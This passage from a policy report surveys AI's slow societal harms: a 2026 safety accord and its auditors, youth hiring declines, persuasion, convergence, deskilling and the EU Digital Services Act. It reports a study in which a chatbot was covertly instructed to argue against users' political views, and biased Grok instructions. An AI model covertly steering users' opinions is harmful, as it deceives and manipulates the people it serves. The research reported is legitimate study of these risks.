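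Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) describes the accord's four layers of oversight. Each company has internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended. An internal team checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator assesses them independently, and a committee of independent board members oversees the results. The accord creates no new legal duties. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Trump called it morally binding and said that AI firms should police themselves.

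*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies agreed to deadlines for these steps. By 31 December 2026, each will form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance. There is no deadline for completing an audit.

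Under the accord, the auditor assesses whether the "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical threats and models that hack into systems in unintended ways. The phrase "areas like" would let a company include other areas, but nothing obliges it to. An auditor could find that a company's filters block every request about pathogens and give it a clean report, even while the company's model was flooding local news sites with invented stories. The audit mainly checks whether the company's safeguards work, and the company has considerable freedom to choose them.

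Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord doesn't specify who is qualified to audit an AI company or what makes an auditor independent. Two companies could therefore keep the same promise with very different audits, and customers could mistake a narrow audit for a general endorsement. Desai runs a firm that sells AI audits and would probably benefit from stricter standards, but the accord does leave both points undefined.

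### The UK AI Security Institute

The British government set up the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 to test advanced models, and renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, announced that it would concentrate on serious risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. A new team would study criminal misuse with the Home Office, the interior ministry.

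The institute kept some of its work on society, although its new name suggests a remit as narrow as the American ones. Its 2025 research agenda included "societal resilience" and "human influence" alongside weapons and cyberattacks. In December 2025 it reported a survey of about 2,000 British adults in which a third had used AI for emotional support or social interaction in the previous year, and about one in 25 did so daily. It also runs experiments on political persuasion. The 2025 change therefore excluded unfair treatment of individuals and groups more than it did gradual effects on everyone.

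The institute can study these effects more freely than a company's safety team because it doesn't have to connect each one to the release of a particular model. But it is a research body, not a regulator, and it has relied on companies for access to their models. If it found that millions of people had become emotionally dependent on chatbots, it could warn ministers but not order a company to change anything.

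### Why slow harms rarely reach a threshold

The argument for keeping the thresholds narrow is much the same as for the EU Code's short list of specified risks. A company can test its model for dangerous abilities and train it to refuse, and outsiders can repeat the tests. A threshold such as "serious damage to society" would be hard to test and open to dispute, and a company under commercial pressure would probably decide that its model had not reached it. Anthropic gives a related reason for its own policy, which it wants to keep focused on the catastrophic risks it gives the highest priority. A safety team that also had to forecast effects on employment might do less work on the risks from weapons.

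A slow harm can become enormous without any single release reaching a threshold. Suppose 20 models from several companies each add $10 billion to yearly fraud losses. Together they add $200 billion, roughly the scale that OpenAI calls severe, but each company would be right to report that its own model fell far short. The mines on the river raised the same problem, except that here nobody has to consider the other models. Some researchers think people could lose control of AI gradually in much the same way, although the frameworks mostly treat loss of control as something a particular model might cause.

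Anthropic's threshold for automated research weakens the argument that only capabilities can be tested. One way to reach it is for overall AI progress to double in speed, which is a trend over time, not a test result. Automation also only has to plausibly account for much of the change, without proof that it was the cause. A company could write a similar threshold for, for example, the rate at which its business customers stop hiring for jobs that its models can do.

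Job losses would be a worse threshold than faster AI research, because Anthropic can observe AI research from the inside but would have to rely on customers for hiring figures. It also knows roughly how to respond when research speeds up, by tightening security and monitoring its own staff and models, but it has no comparable safeguard against job losses. It could still report the figures, as under the EU Code.

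The state laws are unlikely to fill the gap soon. From January 2027, California's emergency services office will publish a yearly summary of critical safety incidents, but developers have to report only events that meet the definitions in SB 53. Another state department will recommend each year whether to update the definitions that determine which models and companies the law applies to, but it is not required to review which harms count as catastrophic.

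## Job losses from AI

Suppose that 1,000 firms each hire ten junior employees a year. Each firm then adopts an AI tool that drafts documents and checks figures, and the following year each hires eight. No firm dismisses anyone, and every tool works as its maker promised. A reviewer who inspected the firms one at a time would find no injured person, but together the firms hired 2,000 fewer junior employees than the year before.

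Nobody can identify the 2,000 people who would have got those jobs. They would also struggle to show that anyone had wronged them, because a firm doesn't owe anyone a job it decided not to create. Under Smuha's definition of harm as a wrongful setback, there may be no individual harm here.

A single firm's figures would not reveal the loss either. If each firm's hiring varies by chance around an average of ten, the standard deviation is about 3 (the square root of 10), and a year with eight hires is unremarkable. For all 1,000 firms together, the average is 10,000 and the standard deviation is only 100, so a fall of 2,000 is far too large to be chance. The combined figures would show that something had reduced hiring, but not that it was AI. A rise in interest rates, for instance, could make all the firms cut back in the same year. Most of the disagreement about AI and jobs is over such causes.

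### Fewer people hired

The US figures are rather like the example. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that helps states and employers prepare workers for AI. If white-collar employment had kept growing as it did from 2005 to 2019, the US would now have about 33.4 million such jobs, 1.5 million more than the roughly 31.9 million it has. The researchers say that the missing workers are "not being hired in the first place", rather than being laid off.

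The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the old trend would have continued. If white-collar employment would have grown about two-thirds of a percentage point a year more slowly after 2019 anyway, no jobs are missing. The researchers also mention higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom as possible causes. They report that white-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. These figures are better evidence of a real change because they don't depend on a trend, though they don't identify the cause.

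Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, used monthly payroll records for millions of workers from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They sorted occupations into five groups by "exposure" to AI, which is roughly the share of an occupation's tasks that a language model could make much faster. Software developers and customer service workers are highly exposed, while nursing aides are not. They compared workers within the same firm to cancel out anything that affected everyone there equally, such as a bad year for sales. By autumn 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by 16% relative to the least exposed. Older workers had no comparable decline.

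Brynjolfsson and colleagues extended the data to June 2026 in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026). On a simpler measure that does not compare workers within firms, the gap had widened from 15% to 19% in about a year, mainly because employers hired fewer young people. Since November 2022, young people's employment had fallen by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grown by about 10% in the others, which produces the 19% gap (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81) without a fifth of the jobs having disappeared.

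The researchers are fairly cautious about these results. The gap shrinks when they account for education, part of it was developing before generative AI was widely used, and it is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. The results of their comparisons within firms now also depend more on how they set up the analysis.

They found no widespread job losses, and neither did the Budget Lab at Yale. According to Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now*, the lab found that the mix of occupations was broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT's launch. There could still be a large effect on young people. In the sample behind Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the payroll results every month, workers aged 22 to 25 made up only 7.4% of employment in 2022. Even if two-thirds of them worked in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall in that group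 would reduce total employment by less than 1%.

*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, compares new graduates by field of study. Among graduates in the fields most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors. The payroll data show little change in base pay, but both findings can be true. A graduate who wanted to be a programmer and ended up working in a shop earns less even if programmers' salaries stay the same.

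### Interest rates or AI

Iscenko and Curto Millet (2026), in *Looking for the Ladder*, blame interest rates rather than AI for the job losses. They are economists at Google, which has an obvious interest in the answer, but their argument about timing is good. Job advertisements in the occupations most exposed to AI peaked in March and April 2022, just as the Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates and more than six months before ChatGPT appeared. By June 2023, almost half of the fall in young people's employment in software and customer service had already happened. If AI had caused that early fall, firms would have had to reorganise their work around an unreliable new chatbot within about six months.

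They also explain how a general hiring freeze could appear to single out young workers. In an occupation with the same number of workers at every age from 22 to 65, a year without hiring or dismissals would shrink the group aged 22 to 25 by a quarter, because the 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive. Older groups would stay the same size, because as many people age into them as age out. Consistent with this explanation, advertisements for junior and senior posts in exposed occupations fell roughly in parallel.

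In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledged that with their fullest controls, the decline becomes statistically significant only in 2024. Other causes therefore probably explain at least some of the earlier fall. But they also found that the occupations most exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates than others. Builders, for example, are very sensitive to interest rates and barely exposed to AI. The interest-rate data were coarse and did not separate workers by age. The gap also kept widening until mid-2026, well after rates had peaked, which is a better reason to doubt that interest rates explain everything.

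Meng and Chen (2026), in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, checked whether the pattern is new. Using public data on US industries, they found that young people's employment in exposed industries had fallen by about 16% relative to other industries and to older workers. The same calculation gives falls of about 15% after the 2001 recession and 18% after the 2008 recession, when language models could not have been the cause. However, older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs in those recessions, whereas recently their employment seems to have held up. In a separate national survey, Meng and Chen found a decline of about 12% with one method and 2% with another.

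The studies also measure exposure to AI differently. A common measure estimates which tasks a model could do, and a newer one from Anthropic starts from what people use Claude for. Agreement between the two is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because Anthropic counts only tasks rated feasible for a model under the older measure. Neither measure shows whether a particular employer uses AI.

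### Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026), the best study of actual chatbot use, found almost no effect on pay or hours. Humlum and Vestergaard worked with Statistics Denmark to survey 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations highly exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists and software developers. They linked the answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared chatbot users with similar non-users before and after ChatGPT's launch. They could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

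They also found that young people's employment fell in exposed occupations, but the decline was no worse at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots. This is strong evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 did not directly cause the decline. But the employment records end in December 2024, and AI has become far more capable since then. The comparison would also miss any effect that was the same at firms that encouraged chatbot use and firms that didn't. For example, managers at both might have postponed hiring because they expected AI to do the work soon.

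American studies of individual firms have conflicting results. Meng and Chen cite one that found slower junior hiring at firms that adopted AI, and another that linked a coding assistant to more entry-level hiring of software engineers. Semafor reports a study by the company Ramp in which firms grew their workforce by 10.2% in the two years after adopting AI, and their entry-level employment by even more. Growing firms may be more likely to buy new software, so the growth doesn't show that AI created the jobs.

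AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations since 2024, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much. The evidence is too weak to conclude that AI caused all 1.5 million missing jobs, and the Danish results are too old to show that AI is harmless now.

### Why no single model is to blame

Even a perfect estimate of AI's total effect would not show which company was responsible. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 firms in the example use a tool built on one model, and the rest use tools built on competing models. Those 400 firms account for 800 of the 2,000 missing posts. If a regulator took the model off the market and 90% of its customers switched to a similar one, only 80 posts would come back. The developer could truthfully say that its model had eliminated 80 posts, while a trade union could truthfully say that firms using it had cut 800. If every developer counted this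 way, their figures would add up to far fewer than the 2,000 posts lost.

The lost posts may also lead to a shortage of specialists later, which no firm intends. In *Entry-level jobs were actually secret apprenticeships all along*, Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that AI is undermining the training that came with junior jobs, and compares the change to cutting a subsidy. If half of all juniors become experienced specialists, each year's intake at the 1,000 firms will now produce 4,000 specialists instead of 5,000. Each firm saves two salaries and can hope to recruit specialists trained by other firms, but they can't all do that.

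This would matter less if AI could soon replace the specialists too, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues find that employment has so far risen among experienced workers whose jobs depend on knowledge gained through practice.

### Laws on redundancies and reporting

No body that reviews research or AI products is required to consider the loss of the 2,000 jobs. An IRB is not allowed to treat job losses like these as a research risk, a company following the EU's Code of Practice can decide that they are not a systemic risk, and no major developer's safety framework sets a threshold for them. Labour ministries are responsible for employment, but they do not review AI models and usually learn about a new one when the public does.

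Redundancy laws require some warning of job losses. In the United States, the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification Act of 1988 generally requires employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice before closing a site or making a mass layoff, which usually means at least 50 people and a third of the staff there. A company that replaced 60 of its 100 customer service staff with a chatbot would have to give notice, but would not have to mention the chatbot. In the EU, an employer planning collective redundancies must also tell workers' representatives the reasons. Neither law would apply to the 1,000 firms, since they dismissed nobody.

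In March 2025 New York State added a question to its layoff notices about whether automation, including AI, was a cause. According to press reports, no employer said yes in the first months. AI may not have caused any of those layoffs, but employers also had little reason to say it had, since that would annoy their staff and draw political attention. A company that wants to impress investors, however, may credit AI with cuts it would have made anyway.

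The AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act, a bill that US senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley introduced in November 2025, comes closer to addressing the hiring example. It would require major companies and federal agencies to report every quarter how many people they had laid off, hired or retrained because of AI, and how many positions they had decided not to fill because of it. The number of unfilled positions is the relevant one for the 2,000 posts, but it is also the hardest to report honestly, because a manager who planned from the start to hire eight people has no empty position to declare.

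It would be better to ask employers for facts than to ask them what caused job losses. They could report how many people they recruited, replaced and dismissed, by age and occupation, and when they began using AI for the work. Statisticians could then estimate AI's effect by comparing firms. Meng and Chen call for data of this kind, and the Danish study shows that a statistical office can collect them. But the process can be slow, since the study's March 2026 paper used employment records that were already 15 months old.

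### Who holds the data now

Much of the American evidence depends on data from private companies. Stanford's dashboard is much faster than the Danish research, but it relies on ADP's payroll records and Anthropic's published figures on how people in each occupation use Claude. Those figures separate tasks that people hand over completely from tasks they do together with the model. The distinction is useful because young people's employment has fallen mainly in occupations where users hand over the work. But Anthropic has data only on its own users and is not obliged to keep publishing it.

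AI companies also fund some of the research. According to Axios' *Anthropic, OpenAI join $500 million AI jobs push* (2026), OpenAI's foundation and Anthropic support RAISE US, which co-wrote the report on missing jobs. That report is unflattering to AI, so there is no sign that the funding softened it. A government should still have figures that do not depend on the goodwill of companies whose products it may want to tax or regulate.

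Official statistics also have weaknesses. The main US household survey has no data for October 2025, when the government was shut down. Brookings' *Traditional labor market data isn’t keeping up with jobs* points out that standard statistics can miss jobs that new technologies create, which could make the net effect of AI look worse than it is. The US government has shown some interest in better data. In July 2025 the White House told the Labor Department to set up a research hub on AI and work. Work Shift's *FOMO on Economic Mobility* reports that the White House wants to track how AI is changing the tasks within jobs.

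Poor data leave room for much more speculative estimates. In October 2025, the Senate HELP Committee's minority staff warned in *The Big Tech Oligarchs War Against Workers* that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million American jobs in ten years. The staff based that figure on ChatGPT's predictions of which tasks in federal job descriptions a machine could do. Even if those predictions were right, they would not show whether employers will choose to replace workers with machines.

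### The case for leaving jobs to economic policy

Many economists would say that product reviewers should not consider job losses, because replacing labour is one of the main ways societies get richer. About 40% of American workers were in farming in 1900, and fewer than 2% are today. A reviewer who had blocked the tractor to protect farm workers would have kept most of their grandchildren in farming. If eight people with an AI tool can do the work of ten, the other two can do other work that people want.

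*Workforce in motion*, a report from the consultancy McKinsey (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026), estimates that the US economy could create more jobs over the next decade than automation replaces. The new jobs may appear far from the lost ones, where a reviewer of one product would not see them.

Another advantage of economic policy is that governments can help people without first determining why they lost their jobs. A clerk who is out of work needs the same income and training whether the cause was a chatbot or a rise in interest rates. Governments can tax the gains from AI and spend the money on people who lose out. According to Irwin and Brown, Gene Sperling, who advised three Democratic presidents on the economy, would rather spend it on creating jobs in areas such as care and education than on compensating people for not having a job.

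This is a convincing argument against letting a product reviewer block a model because it would eliminate jobs. The reviewer could not measure the effect, would mostly send customers to a competitor, and might prevent a large gain. But the argument assumes that the gain will arrive, and so far there is limited evidence of it. *Frozen job ladder*, by economists at the Canadian bank RBC, compares US productivity growth at an annual rate of 0.8% in a recent quarter with growth above 3% when computers and the internet spread. The bank takes this as a reason to doubt that AI has transformed the labour market yet. If jobs disappear without much extra output, there is also less money to compensate the workers who lose them.

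Existing policies also serve dismissed workers better than people who were never hired. American unemployment insurance generally requires a record of recent earnings, so a graduate who has never found a job usually gets nothing. Governments can close this gap, as Denmark does by letting new graduates who join an unemployment fund claim a reduced benefit. Retraining is harder. Ramírez and colleagues estimate that about 11 million American workers may have to leave declining occupations, and that only about one in seven could move into a growing one with little or no retraining. Around 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certificate.

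A government that wants to expand training needs to know early which occupations to prepare for, but nobody in the United States has a duty to tell it. Developers could give the first warning by sending the labour ministry their test results before releasing a model. A few months' notice is short compared with a three-year degree, but it could help the ministry decide which courses to fund or where to subsidise junior posts. The test results would only show what the model can do, so the ministry would also need hiring figures from employers to find out whether they were changing their hiring in response.

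Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma", in which governments that act too early may entrench measures that don't work, while those that wait for conclusive data may leave people unprotected. Reporting duties are a reasonable response. They take employers and developers some time, but they would be worth having even if AI created more jobs than it destroyed, because the reports would show labour ministries where the new jobs were.

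## AI's effects on public knowledge and opinion

Governments publish employment figures every month, but no statistic measures people's ability to find out what is true. AI would damage public knowledge if individuals and institutions lost some of that ability, or if they came to depend on so few sources that one error could mislead nearly everyone. A chatbot that misinforms a voter about a tax proposal harms her individually. If most voters rely on the same chatbot, it also harms society, because hardly anyone is left to notice the mistake and correct it.

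Changing people's minds is not harmful in itself. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) cites nine trials in which conversations with AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories by an average of 0.45 standard deviations. A reviewer who treated every change of opinion as harm would have to classify those conversations as harmful.

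AI could cause harm by persuading people of false or one-sided claims, by making what people write and think more alike, by weakening skills that people stop practising, or by flooding the internet with easily produced text and images. Of these, researchers have studied persuasion most thoroughly.

### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with people who are good at arguing. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI model or a human who tried to persuade them, and then rated it again. A comparison group chatted with an AI model about a non-political topic.

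AI shifted opinion by about 13 points. Randomly recruited online workers shifted it by 4.7 points on average, and professional canvassers by 6.9. The 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted it by 8.3, even though they had chosen the topics and spent about eight paid hours preparing. When 43 of the debaters returned after studying what the AI would have said in their place, they shifted opinion by 9.7 points, which was not a statistically significant improvement.

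The AI's main advantage was probably volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted its effect well, whether or not the claims were accurate. Participants who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up (a correlation of 0.05). This last result is more worrying for public knowledge than the 13 points, because it suggests that people can't easily filter out false claims.

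The AI also raised more money than canvassers from a firm that had collected donations for Save the Children. The canvassers increased the average amount people gave from a £1 bonus by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. But the effects on opinion mostly faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

These participants had agreed to discuss politics with a chatbot for a median of 14 minutes, which few people ordinarily do. Velez and colleagues therefore built their own chatbot and had 3,160 registered US voters use it for four weeks before the experiment began. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot was secretly instructed to argue against the user's view on universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Everyone else used an unmodified chatbot, and some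 of them had one openly persuasive conversation at the end.

If the proposal had been on a ballot, eight weeks of covert argument would have moved the vote by 1 percentage point (95% confidence interval −1.6 to 3.7), while the single open conversation would have moved it by 21 points (17 to 25). A more sensitive index of three questions detected a covert effect about a tenth as large as the open conversation's effect.

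The covert chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income. It did so in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never encountered the subject, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. Users whose habits created more opportunities received over twice as many arguments but were no more persuaded, perhaps because a passing mention has much less effect than a real discussion. Users also rated the covert chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it, so a company that tried this might lose customers.

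The contrast between 1 point and 21 probably overstates the difference in lasting effects, because the researchers measured the open conversation's effect immediately afterward. If it faded as much as the AI's effect did in the British experiments, about 3 of the 21 points would remain after several months. The covert instructions were also deliberately restrained, and a company could train a model to be more persuasive instead of just instructing it. On the other hand, few people have firm views on basic income, so a covert campaign about a presidential candidate would probably achieve even less.

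The Yale and Columbia IRBs classed this experiment as exempt from full review. Even in a full review, the long-range effects clause would have kept them from considering that a propagandist might learn from the results.

### Convergence

In *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate*, Dong and Yakura (2026) asked native and non-native English speakers to write metaphors. Some worked alone, some received metaphors from an AI model, and some wrote their own metaphors and used AI only to help explain them. The researchers then calculated how similar each metaphor was to the average of the others on the same topic.

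| Writers | Without AI | AI supplied ideas | AI polished explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

Higher numbers mean more similar metaphors. AI-supplied ideas narrowed the range of metaphors in both groups. AI polishing made little difference to the metaphors but made the explanations more alike. Independent judges generally rated writers' work as more creative when AI had supplied the ideas, so each writer has a good reason to accept them, even though the group's work becomes less varied. Firms that share a hiring algorithm face much the same conflict between private and collective interests.

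For *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals. AI then wrote another version of each paragraph, which the writers could edit until it reflected their views. About 10,000 readers rated both versions without knowing which was which. AI assistance made the writers seem more extreme in their opinions (by 4.5 points out of 100) and more confident (by 7.8 points). The AI-assisted paragraphs also seemed more alike on 22 of the 29 qualities that readers rated.

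The writers could have corrected these distortions, but they edited only 23% of the AI paragraphs and preferred the AI version to their own 63% of the time. Warning a new group of writers that AI tends to make opinions seem more extreme did not change this. AI could therefore make the public look more certain and extreme than it is, without changing anybody's mind. This would also reduce public knowledge, because people learn what their neighbours think partly from what those neighbours write.

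There is some evidence of convergence in science. Hao, Xu and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus*, examined 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI published about three times as many papers as those who didn't, but groups of AI-assisted papers covered a 4.63% narrower range of topics than groups of other papers. Only 0.75% of the papers used AI, so the result does not show that science as a whole has narrowed by that much, and most of the AI-assisted papers used methods older than chatbots. AI may also not have caused the narrowing, since scientists may turn to it because they already work in popular fields with plenty of data.

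### Loss of skill

Liu, Christian and colleagues studied whether people get worse at a task after AI has helped them with it. In the first experiment of *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), participants worked on 12 fraction problems with or without an AI assistant, then everyone worked on three more without it. The AI group solved 57% of the final three problems and the other group solved 74%. The AI group also gave up on more of them.

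Some of that gap came from the experiment's design. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but weak participants with an AI assistant could ask it for the answers. The exclusions removed 43 of the 163 people without AI and only six of the 191 with it, so more weak participants stayed in the AI group. A second experiment, with 667 people, fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap shrank to 71% against 77%, and the difference in giving up was no longer significant. People who had mainly asked for answers did worse (65%) than people who had asked for hints (76%), but participants chose how to use the assistant, so other differences between the two groups could explain this.

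The most important skill here is telling true reports from false ones. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, had 67 people judge over a month whether news items were real or fake. Discussing an item with AI made their judgements 21% more accurate. By the fourth week, however, their unaided accuracy on new items immediately after these discussions was 15.3% lower than at the start. Their unaided accuracy before each discussion did not change significantly, so the drop does not show that the AI eroded their judgement. They may have been tired, or have got used to the AI doing the work during that session. Even so, a month of expert help had not taught them to detect fake news on their own.

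The effect also depends on how a company designs its assistant. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) found no significant loss of unaided performance when the assistant gave complete solutions only on request. Feedback that prompted users to reflect on their thinking led them to delegate less and improved their later results. A product reviewer could test for loss of skill quite easily by comparing what users can do alone before and after using the product, much as a hospital could measure its doctors' detection rates without the polyp detector.

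### Cheap synthetic content

AI-generated text and images can mislead people directly. Rani and colleagues recount that in May 2023, people shared AI-generated reports of an explosion near the Pentagon thousands of times before anyone debunked them. Fakes can also make people doubt things that are true. In survey experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Kaylyn Jackson Schiff and colleagues found that politicians could regain some support by dismissing a true written report of a scandal as misinformation. This mostly failed when there was video. It may work better as convincing fake video becomes common, though the experiments did not test that.

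Chatbots and AI search summaries can also weaken the sources they draw on. Maria del Rio-Chanona and colleagues estimated that activity on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions, fell by 25% within six months of ChatGPT's launch, compared with similar sites where ChatGPT was less available or less useful. A programmer who asks a chatbot gets a quick answer, but nobody else can read or correct it. The Pew Research Center found that in March 2025, Google users clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared and 15% when it did not. Part of that difference may come from the kinds of question that trigger a summary. Fewer clicks mean less income for the publishers whose reporting the summaries use.

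Synthetic content may also harm future models. Earlier research cited in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) found that training models on the output of other models can make them worse and cause them to lose rare cases. Developers can avoid some of this by selecting their training data carefully. All these results are about particular websites or models, and nobody has shown that synthetic content has made the public as a whole worse informed.

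### From one user to millions

A shift of 1 percentage point makes almost no difference to any individual, but it could decide a close vote. Suppose 4.98 million people support a proposal and 5.02 million oppose it. Half of the opponents use a chatbot that covertly argues for the proposal, and it changes the minds of 1% of those users. About 25,100 people switch sides, and the proposal passes by about 10,200 votes.

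Now suppose that half of all voters use a chatbot, split evenly between two that argue for opposite sides. About 12,500 votes switch in each direction, and the proposal still fails. The total effect therefore depends on whether different companies' models push voters in the same direction, which an experiment with one chatbot can't show.

The evidence so far suggests that different models' unintended biases mostly point the same way. In the British writing experiment, no two of the three models significantly distorted readers' impressions in opposite directions. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) found that models from five countries took similar positions on abstract political questions, though they were more centrist on concrete ones. Choosing a different company's model may therefore give a user less political variety than it seems to.

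Developers' deliberate choices can lead AI tools to favour different sides of an issue. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked nine models to improve people's posts while preserving their meaning. The edits tended to shift posts in a consistent direction, and one of Google's models made posts more favourable to abortion. They also tested the instructions behind a feature on X that uses Grok to explain posts. The explanations supported anti-abortion posts more often than pro-abortion-rights ones. Removing one line that told Grok to challenge "mainstream narratives" made the bias statistically undetectable.

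These two biases might cancel out in a national average, but if people who already disagree choose different chatbots, the groups could drift further apart while the average stays the same. A balanced market is therefore not enough to protect public debate.

Tsirtsis and colleagues also modelled how a bias spreads between people. In the simplest version, everyone gives some weight to their original opinion and the rest to other people's posts, which AI has edited. Suppose the average opinion is 50 on a scale of 0 to 100 and the AI moves each post a tenth of the way towards 70. The average post is then 52, a shift of 2 points. Readers move towards what they see and write new posts, which the AI edits again. If people give 30% of the weight to their original opinions, the average opinion eventually settles at about 53.8:

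shift = 2 × 0.7 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.7) ≈ 3.8 points

In simulations on part of Twitter's real network, the final shift was up to 8.9 times the initial one. The editing bias was measured, but its spread was modeled on the assumption that people keep averaging other people's views and never discount a post because it sounds like AI. The 8.9 is also the largest result from many combinations of assumptions, so it would be a mistake to multiply the 1 point from the covert chatbot by it.

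| Study | What the researchers measured | Evidence about a whole population |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues | Individuals' opinions and donations | None |
| Velez and colleagues | Individuals' opinions after eight weeks of use | None, though they note that small effects could matter in a close election |
| Röttger and colleagues | Readers' impressions of texts from three models | Shows that the models' distortions mostly align |
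| Dong and Yakura | Variety across a pool of metaphors | Measured directly, but only in an experiment |
| Hao and colleagues | Range of topics in published papers | Measured in real science, without showing cause |
| Tsirtsis and colleagues | Bias in AI-edited posts | Simulated |
| *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* | Nothing, as it is a mathematical model | Assumed |

### The EU Digital Services Act

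The EU's Code of Practice lists large-scale manipulation as a specified risk, and Google DeepMind's safety framework sets a threshold for it, but neither document specifically covers convergence or lost skills. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has a broader remit and applies its strictest rules to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The number of users is a sensible basis for deciding who needs a review of societal harm, because a small bias matters more when it reaches more people.

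Article 34 requires these companies to assess the risks from their services at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must consider negative effects on "civic discourse and electoral processes", whether or not anyone has posted anything illegal. Article 35 then requires them to take reasonable, proportionate and effective steps to reduce the risks, such as labelling deepfakes or changing how they recommend posts. Independent auditors check whether the companies have complied, and approved researchers can request data.

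The large platforms published their first risk reports and audits in late 2024. A coalition of civil society groups complained that the reports concentrated on harmful posts by users, paid too little attention to platform design, and contained few figures that outsiders could check. Audits only partly solve this problem, because an auditor can confirm that a company followed a reasonable procedure without finding out whether public debate got better or worse.

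The European Commission has been slow to enforce the Digital Services Act on elections. In December 2024, after Romania's constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election, the Commission opened an investigation into how TikTok managed election risks. That case was still open a year later, when the Commission issued its first fine under the Act. It fined X €120 million for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstructing researchers' access to data. These violations are easier to prove than damage to civic discourse, although researchers need the data to study such damage. In January 2026 the Commission also began investigating whether X had properly assessed the risks of adding Grok to its service.

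The Digital Services Act now covers at least part of a general-purpose chatbot. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). It was the first AI chatbot designated under the Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA*). OpenAI had declared 159.1 million EU users of its search function (Rijo, 2026, *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users*). Rijo gives the compliance deadline as the end of December, while Stanciuc gives the end of November.

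Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, explain that the DSA's duties apply to ChatGPT's search function, and expect many questions about the designation to be settled only through the Commission's supervision. One is whether the duties cover answers ChatGPT gives without searching. ChatGPT may not need to search when a user asks it to rewrite a political post, so OpenAI's assessment could omit the kind of editing bias that researchers have measured. If OpenAI assessed only searches, it could report on the sources ChatGPT cites for an election but ignore how it rewrites voters' own arguments.

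Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that EU law would prevent such a bias. The AI Act treats a system as high-risk if its provider intends it to influence an election, and providers of writing assistants do not intend this. The researchers think the Digital Services Act (DSA) falls short too. That may be too pessimistic for the largest platforms, since the DSA's phrase "civic discourse" is broad enough for the Commission to ask about AI editing. But the phrase does not specify how much bias is acceptable.

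### The free-speech objection

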